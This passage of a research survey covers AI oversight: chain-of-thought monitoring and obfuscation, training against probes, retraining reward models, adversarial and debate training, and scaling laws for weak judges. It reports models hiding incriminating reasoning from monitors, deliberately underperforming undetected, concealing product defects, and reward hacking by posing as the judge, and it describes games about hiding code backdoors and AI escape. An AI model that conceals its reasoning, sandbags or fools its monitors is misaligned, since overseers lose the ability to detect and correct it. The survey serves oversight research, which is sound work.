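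Keeping the monitor away from the reasoning may not be enough to prevent obfuscation. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) found that penalties based only on outputs can have a similar effect. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning credits the whole response for the reward that the answer earns. If reasoning that openly mentions cheating tends to precede answers that lose points, training makes such reasoning rarer, even if no grader reads it.

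OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. According to the company's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to mention incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra underperformed on purpose without the monitors detecting it. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

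OpenAI's overview does not attribute the decline to training against a monitor, and other changes can make reasoning harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design used in Astra. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

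According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend using automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but never showing those graders the model's step-by-step reasoning. A separate live monitor looks for misaligned actions and can pause the run.

Companies have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of several models during training, including in 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and notes that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the reasoning in 8% of episodes for three of its models.

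Redwood also describes a case that OpenAI's tests would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. The penalty would apply to only 15 episodes in a million, but over a very long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed concerning admissions of this sort.

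Damage of this kind may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied a 120-billion-parameter model that had learned to conceal product defects after training on documents that described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and nobody had penalised the model's reasoning, yet a monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive responses. After 700 steps of further training for monitorability, the model disclosed defects more often and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining deception. But the researchers had planted the concealment and knew what to test for. A developer who doesn't know what a model has learned to hide would find it harder to confirm a recovery.

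### Keeping some monitors out of training

Researchers disagree most about probes and other tools that read a model's internals. Some want to train with them, and others want to reserve them for detection. Goodfire's *Intentional design* presents using such tools to shape training as the future of AI development, a view in which the company has a commercial interest. Critics call training against them "the most forbidden technique".

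The best reason to train with internals is that some goals are hard to specify any other way. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, gives the example of whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched. Both cases can produce identical outputs, so a judge that sees only outputs cannot reward one and not the other. Nanda, who also co-wrote the study with Wong, adds that all training puts pressure on some imperfect proxy, and that whether internals hold up worse than outputs under this pressure is an empirical question. In his view, training follows the easiest path, so a probe that can be fooled is still good enough if fooling it is harder than learning the desired behaviour.

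The best argument against penalising bad behaviour with a monitor during training is that a developer needs at least one detector that training has not touched. A reader who replied to Nanda argued that a developer who trains against bad outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who also trains against the chain of thought can still check the internals. If training has used the internals too and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the behaviour there as well, and the developer has no untouched detector left to tell which. The same reader expected companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proved that it causes concealment, but thought companies should first have to show that it does not.

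Nanda replied that a model's internals can be monitored in more than one way. If training breaks a linear probe, a non-linear one or a probe for a different concept might still work. Wong and colleagues' results support this for probes. Drift was concentrated in the layer that the penalized probe read, with some in a nearby layer, and probes on more distant layers kept their signal. But training against one judge cut its accuracy on hacks by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30–34%. Because judges share errors, a judge that a developer holds back from training may already be compromised.

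Developers also have to use a held-out monitor sparingly. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on its training runs to raise alerts. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Investigating an alert and repairing the cause puts little optimisation pressure on the classifier. But if developers restarted runs until one finished without alerts, they would select for policies whose bad behaviour the classifier misses. This would be best-of-n sampling over whole training runs, though n would be far smaller than the number of responses a penalty would score.

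Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain during the run, for example every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Repeated retraining removes the model's ways of evading the probe one by one, and he expects the model to end up with representations that can't be read with any probe.

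## Retraining the overseer as the optimiser changes

Nanda's worry about repeated retraining concerns probes. For reward models and judges that read only text, the more familiar danger is too little retraining.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between responses that the initial policy wrote. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those in its training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

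The earlier example of a proxy that keeps rewarding length shows why more data from the same policy doesn't help. Suppose quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and the first policy writes between 50 and 150 words. A reward model that can fit only a straight line learns that longer is better, and it still rewards length after training has pushed the policy to 300 words. Another million comparisons of the first policy's answers wouldn't correct this, because those answers are all in the range where longer is better.

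Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this formally. Let L_i(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with weights θ on pairs of responses from policy i. If θ_1 is the best set of weights for the first policy's responses and θ_i the best set for policy i, then by definition

L_i(θ_1) ≥ L_i(θ_i)

With unlimited data from the first policy, training finds θ_1, so any gap between the two sides remains. The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, the same weights would be best for every policy and the gap would vanish.

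### Iterated RLHF

The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and repeat the whole process. One round of iterated RLHF runs as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. People, or a gold model standing in for them, choose the better one.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discards the old ones.
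4. A new reward model learns from the result, starting from the same untrained checkpoint each time.
5. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the new reward model, and that policy writes the responses for the next round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxy had 70 million, and each round supplied comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold reward dropped sharply beyond a distance of about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances under all three ways of choosing the data, as long as each round's policy started again from the original model.

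One of the three used only the newest comparisons. Its fourth reward model was trained on the same number of labels as the first, yet it avoided the collapse. This is good evidence for updating, because only the policy that generated the responses had changed.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample of constant size from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more labels. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so the increase from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons may matter more than a later increase of the same size.

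Methods that used less compute to keep old information did less well. Averaging either the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds gave no real improvement over using the latest model alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, the mean and the minimum of the scores came close to the pooled result by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, although it discarded what the previous policy had learned. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, with mean gold reward at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy produced steady improvement but couldn't correct the worst runs. Updating the overseer may therefore not be enough to fix a policy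 that has already over-optimised.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation. The proxy and gold model scores diverged at high KL in every round, most quickly in the first.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

New comparisons cost money and time, so Ackermann and colleagues looked for a way to update the reward model without any. Their method gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

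weight = [π_i(chosen) / π_1(chosen)] × [π_i(rejected) / π_1(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the first to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Averaged over enough data, the weighted loss on the first policy's responses equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's. In the example about length, this works if the first policy occasionally wrote 300-word answers, but weighting cannot make up for a dataset that contains none.

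The weights also become extreme quickly. If each of the 50 tokens in a summary becomes 10% more likely, the whole summary becomes 117 times as likely, and the formula multiplies two such ratios. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight rises tenfold, keeping the same bound takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

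To make the weights less extreme, the experiments raise them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that should count 1,000 times as much as another counts only 0.7% more. At each retraining, the method also resets PPO's critic and starts measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO with the same number of training samples. Both figures are averages over three runs. Results also improved for larger models and on a second task, writing short chat replies, although the gain for chat was only about 3 points.

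The reweighting may not be responsible for most of this gain. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the new reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 also gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, which would be surprising if the weights produced most of the gain. The later study of gradient regularisation, which Ackermann also led, obtained a large gain on summarisation by resetting the KL reference without retraining the reward model.

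### Updating at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model after every training step on mathematics problems. The reward model reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution. As an outside check, a program extracts the solution's final answer and compares it with the reference.

In a test, the program accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. It recognised only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse the rest. Cooper uses the program only where it is reliable. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. The algorithm then picks a solution that the program accepted and has an assistant language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. If the program accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again. The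 reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. Using the policy's rejected solutions as the bad examples would have been simpler, but 28% of the solutions that the program rejected in the test were correct.

| Source of the reward | Qwen policy, 1.5B | Llama policy, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
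| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. Under the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120, as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

Updating the overseer clearly prevented the collapse, but it improved on the program alone by only half a point, which differences between training runs could explain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks that have no such program, where an updated overseer would be most useful.

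The reward model's benchmark accuracy was 89.4% before training and stayed near 89.7% as Cooper updated it. The policy hacked the frozen model but not the updated one, even though the two were almost equally accurate on a fixed test.

Cooper also has a weakness that these runs may not have exposed. If the program accepts none of the policy's 16 solutions to a problem, the algorithm has no good example to start from and skips the reward model update. A policy that had already switched entirely to an exploit would leave many problems without an accepted solution, so the updates would stop when they would be most useful.

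In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model a second input instead of an outside check. Their method, R2M, passes it the policy's hidden states, which are the activations from its last layer. A small attention module extracts useful information from them and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the text. The share of the reward model's own representation starts at 100% and falls along a cosine curve during training.

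After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring response in each group, labelled as chosen, with the lowest-scoring one, labelled as rejected. It then trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer, which takes far less compute than retraining the whole reward model. An extra loss term widens the differences between scores within a group.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining only the scoring layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. On summarisation, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, while retraining the scoring layer alone lowered it to 66.9%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

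The hidden states apparently contain information that the reward model lacked. But they give the policy a second way to change its score, since the representation drift that Wong and colleagues found with probes could also affect a reward model that reads hidden states. Win rates would not show this drift until the responses got worse.

### Practising against an adversary

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy does. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, alter responses in ways that should never improve them, such as misspellings, word swaps and unrelated sentences, and penalise the reward model whenever the altered version scores higher. If r(x) is the score of the original and r(x′) that of the altered copy, the penalty is

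max(0, r(x′) − r(x))²

People don't have to label anything new, because the alteration itself determines which version should win.

The researchers tested the result by editing rejected responses for up to 512 steps, or until they outscored the chosen ones. Against simple spelling and word edits, the ordinary reward model failed in 93% of cases and the trained one in 63%. Against substitutions that kept the text fluent, both failed in at least 97% of cases, although the trained model took more steps to fool. Protection against one kind of edit often didn't extend to another, so the best model combined several kinds of training.

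When Tamber and colleagues used these reward models in RLHF, an LLM judge preferred the policy from the combined training in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The preferred policies also moved less from their starting point. These gains were modest, but they came without an improvement in benchmark accuracy. A reward model with stronger adversarial training produced a better policy than the ordinary one, even though it had a higher loss on ordinary comparisons.

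Fixed kinds of alteration cover only the errors that a researcher thought of. As Tamber and colleagues describe it, a method called Adv-RM instead trains a separate policy to write poor responses that score highly, then uses them as bad examples. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, let both sides learn. A generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution, and a process reward model judges the new version:

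| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejected | −1 | −1 |

A program decides whether the step is still correct by comparing its numbers, terms and order of operations with a reference solution. The two models take turns training, for five gradient updates each. On one dice problem, the generator's errors began as simple miscounts and ended as unweighted averages of probabilities that should have been weighted.

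Juneja and colleagues then used the process reward model to guide four larger models through mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier process reward model, but a plain average of the benchmark scores they list gives a gain of about 2.3. When used as the reward for training a 12-billion-parameter policy, the new model raised the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 problem set from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when the earlier model was used.

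The reward model still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such mistakes. Training against an adversary helps only with the errors that the adversary finds, and a policy in training may find others. The reward model stays frozen during the policy's training unless its developer keeps updating it.

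### Chasing the last exploit

Each retraining gives the optimiser a new target, so the outcome depends on how the two sides respond to each other. The game matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In the oversight version, the optimiser uses flaw A or flaw B, and the overseer can guard against only one at a time.

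Suppose both sides move at the same time, each responding to the other's last move. The optimiser starts with A while the overseer guards B. The overseer switches to A, the optimiser moves to B, the overseer switches to B, and the optimiser returns to A. This four-round cycle repeats forever, and the optimiser gets through in half of the rounds.

With equal stakes, the overseer couldn't have guaranteed a better average. Suppose instead that the optimiser scores 3 points for getting through with A and 1 for getting through with B. The cycle stays the same, and the optimiser averages (3 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 point a round. An overseer that guarded A at random three-quarters of the time would hold that average to 0.75, whether the optimiser used A (3 × 1/4) or B (1 × 3/4). The overseer in the cycle does worse because it responds only to the last move and so guards A too rarely.

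The players can find the better mix if each responds to the other's whole history of moves instead of the latest one. The share of rounds in which the overseer guards A then approaches three-quarters. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares settle in this way in every finite two-player game where one side gains what the other loses. Only the averages settle, however, and in any single round the overseer still guards one flaw and leaves the other open.

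Training the overseer on comparisons pooled across rounds resembles responding to the optimiser's whole history, while training on only the newest data resembles responding to its last move. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling worked best, which fits this interpretation, but the evidence for it is weak. A constant-size sample from all rounds also includes past data, yet it only slightly outperformed the newest data. The gold scores also do not show whether later policies returned to old flaws, which would be the sign of a cycle.

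A reward model with enough capacity can also learn to reject both flaws, A and B, which ends the cycle. Matching pennies fits an overseer that forgets the old flaw when it learns the new one. Ashby's regulator of fixed capacity faces the same trade-off. Juneja and colleagues guard against this forgetting by drawing the reward model's bad examples from past versions of the generator as well as the current one.

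Cycles can also arise from the training algorithm. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step. Juneja and colleagues damp the spiral with an update that doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. When they replaced it with the ordinary update, the guided solver's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.2%.

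They also argue that this kind of update converges to the game's equilibrium if each player has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Their argument is incomplete. These terms make each player's own problem well behaved, but when one side's gain isn't the other's loss, the interaction between the players can still prevent convergence. They say that they do not claim to find the equilibrium with neural networks.

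### How soon retraining has to come

An updated overseer is frozen between updates, so a flaw can take hold if they are too far apart. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs implies that exploitation begins after a pattern has earned very roughly 270 rewards. Individual runs will vary, so suppose as an illustration that a flaw takes hold after 234 to 804 rewarded answers. If it earns five rewards a step, that happens after

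234/5 ≈ 47 steps to 804/5 ≈ 161 steps

A developer who doesn't know where in this range a flaw falls has to plan for 47 steps. The rate will probably rise above five, because each reward makes the pattern more common. If it rises by 2% a step, the range shrinks to about 33 to 73 steps.

Sampling, labelling and refitting all have to fit into this interval. If labelling is slow, the developer can pause the policy's training while people label, but every update is then expensive.

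Retraining too often can also do harm. Ackermann and colleagues retrained after every 100,000 responses and got worse results when they retrained after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect that PPO's critic, which is restarted with each new reward model, needs time to become accurate. At 256 responses a step, the range of 47 to 161 steps is only about 12,000 to 41,000 responses. GRPO has no critic, so it may work with shorter intervals, and Cooper's updates at every step did not destabilise GRPO training.

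### Where the new labels come from

The main objection to all these loops, raised by Wang, Tian and colleagues, is that two models that adapt to each other may settle on a shared error. The way R2M builds its pairs shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward model gives a wrong answer a score of 2 and a right one a score of 1. R2M then records the wrong answer as the better one, and training widens the gap. If most pairs are in the right order, the reward model can still improve on average, as R2M's did. But if it is consistently wrong about some kind of answer, its own rankings can't correct the error. The policy's hidden states might, if they distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

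| Method | When the overseer changes | What the labels cover | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | After each round | Pairs of the current policy's responses | Gold model, in place of people |
| Off-policy correction | After every 100,000 responses | Pairs of the first policy's responses | The original labels |
| Cooper | At every step | A correct solution and an altered copy | Program with an answer key |
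| R2M | At every step | Pairs of the current policy's responses | The reward model's own scores |
| Adversarial training with fixed alterations | Before the policy's training | Responses and altered copies | The way the copies are made |
| Adversarial training with a generator | Before the policy's training | Steps that the generator rewrote | Program with reference solutions |

Of these methods, only iterated RLHF collects outside judgments of the current policy's bad responses. Cooper uses an outside check to identify the policy's good solutions, but it gets its bad examples from an assistant model, which may never write the kind of answer that the policy is using to exploit the reward model. Off-policy correction adds no information about responses that people have not seen.

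A developer who chooses well what to label does not need many new labels. Suppose again that five of the 256 answers in each step contain a flaw and are rewarded. A reviewer who samples at random from all the answers would need about 152 labels for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. If the overseer accepts 50 of the 256 answers, the flaw appears in a tenth of those, and 29 labels on accepted answers are enough. The developer also has to label some rejected answers to find good ones that the overseer wrongly rejected. Teaching a reward model to recognise a flaw takes more examples than noticing it. How many more is an open question, because the bound by Aouad and colleagues on the gain from M comparisons assumes that the developer picks the pairs in advance.

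In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the new labels are correct by definition, because the same gold model provides the labels and measures the result. If human labellers share the reward model's mistakes, retraining on their labels would reinforce those mistakes. This risk grows as the policy's work becomes harder for people to check.

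## Weaker judges over stronger systems

Checking also becomes harder when systems improve faster than their overseers. One view is that the success of oversight depends on the capability gap, the difference in skill between the overseer and the system, so a judge that works today will fail when it oversees a strong enough successor. The other view is that success depends on the judge's own skill, and that a good judge stays useful even over systems that outperform it.

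The two accounts are hard to tell apart when several judges oversee the same policy, because the most skilled judge also has the most favourable gap and both accounts predict that it will do best. Only comparisons across policies can separate them. Wang's cross-policy comparisons pointed towards the judge's own skill, but nearly all of the judges were at least as large as the policy.

### Checking and solving

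A weaker judge can oversee a stronger system only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. Language models also do better at checking than at solving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that five models solved 60–74% of a set of programming problems or visual puzzles, but judged proposed solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. Accepting every solution would have given a model a judging score about equal to its solve rate, so the improvement comes from the models catching errors they had not avoided when solving.

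The advantage can disappear. The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested graded poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. A fluent error may also force the judge to redo the work, as with the wrong last sum in the solution about Randy's pictures. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a judge grading final answers may still have to solve the problem after finding a flaw in the reasoning, because the flaw does not prove that the answer is wrong. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an LLM judge supplies the reward.) Brown-Cohen and Kenton write, in a post with the same title, that one attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to read during training.

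### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each language model receives two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

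p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The model then relates the rating in a game to general capability g, for which Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies. Below some level g₁ a system can't play the game at all, and above some level g₂ it has nothing left to learn. Between the two, the game rating rises in a straight line:

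E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Below g₁ the rating stays at E₁, and above g₂ it stays at the value it reached at g₂. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues dropped a flat stage when the data didn't justify it.

One of the four games is Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and the judge is the Guard. The third game involves hiding a backdoor in a program, and the fourth is a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from its developer.

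| Game | Guard's rating as capability rises | Houdini's rating as capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor in code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The two accounts of oversight are special cases of this model. When the Houdini's line is flat, as in debate, the result depends only on the Guard's skill. In the backdoor game, it depends mostly on the Houdini. The more capable models in that game more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their backdoors were no harder to spot.

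The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed. Let G be the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the gap between their ratings in the game. If both lines have a slope of 1, n equal steps succeed with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

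Suppose G is 400. If the game favours the Guard enough that D is 0, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. If D is 400, it succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Intermediate overseers therefore help only in games that already favour the Guard.

The rates in the table are low even with the best number of steps for each game. Debate's higher rate of 51.7% still amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge that guesses between two sides wins half the time.

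All four figures are extrapolated from fitted lines. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general capability, so no pair that played had a 400-point gap. The calculation also assumes that the lines stay straight and that the steps fail independently. The Houdinis were deceptive only because they were prompted to be, and the debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. The model is more useful for showing which properties of a task favour the overseer than for estimating the chance of success with a particular system.

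### Training a critic against the policy

Debate had the flattest Houdini line, which is encouraging, but Engels and colleagues did not train the debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to train models on competition-level mathematics problems.

The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted both as a solver, which wrote solutions, and as a critic, which argued against them. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It read the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the answer key, and decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six of them accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both roles could reason privately first, but critiques were limited to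 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

In the baseline, the solver trained against the same judge without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add commentary in which it posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

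With a critic, the judge's verdicts went on tracking correctness for much longer. Accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training with the answer key. In unrounded figures, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's reward and the true one. That is a difference of only 2.1 points, and the 77.3% comes from a single run. The comparison is also generous to the baseline, because stopping at its peak takes an answer key, so accuracy that lasts is worth more than a slightly higher peak. It comes at a price, since debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

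Two simpler changes to the baseline gave worse results. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy hacked the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

### A fixed judge with a critic that adapts

Unlike retraining, debate training leaves the judge's weights fixed and changes the text it reads. The judge sees each solution with a critique from a model that has been learning from the solver's recent work. If the solver discovers a new trick, the critic receives more reward for exposing it. Nobody supplies new labels, so any extra information about the answer must come from the policy's own ability to find mistakes.

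Training the critic appears to be essential. In preliminary experiments with frozen critics, debate did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. Both roles improved early and had roughly settled by 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of the endless cycles that can occur in matching pennies.

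A critic improves the reward only if it is more convincing when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. A critic then persuades the judge to reject 60% of the wrong answers it would have accepted and 20% of the correct ones. The judge now accepts 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of wrong answers and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of correct ones, so the difference grows to 44 points. If the critic instead persuaded the judge to reject 60% of both, the judge would accept 28% of wrong answers and 36% of correct ones. The difference would drop to 8 points, making the reward worse than it was without the critic.

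Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked it faster. A critique slowed the hacking, and a third turn, in which the solver answered the critique, slowed it further. With the third turn, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with only a critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the third turn. This experiment can't settle the dispute between the two accounts, because weakening the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap.

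The critic's learning seemed to stall early, so Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but progress was slow when the reward depended on persuading the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. The critic could evidently recognise more errors than it could get the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. The task was also harder than ordinary debate, since the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

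### When a critique helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps, and they did not train any of the models. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it wrote a critique that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution and no critic replied. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

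| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
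| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings without a gain, the judges checked less once they had a critique to read. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. The gap in solve rates does not explain where the critic helped, because on code it helped across a gap of 8.5 points but not across gaps of 8.7 and 13.2. Every stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage does not explain it either. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before training starts, a developer can measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks the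 critic's claims.

Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique rather than later rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar result. Judges were 4 points more accurate when the debaters were trained to win, but no more accurate with trained advisers who argued for only one side. They did almost as well with two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, so most of the benefit may come from hearing both sides.

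An older way to help the overseer is to have critic models write comments for people. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such comments helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, though the critics also reported problems that did not exist. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws become easier or harder to find as models grow.

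Prover–verifier games change the solution instead of adding a critique. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, and the solutions became easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues point out that this method optimises for clear reasoning and not directly for true conclusions.

### Persuasion without truth

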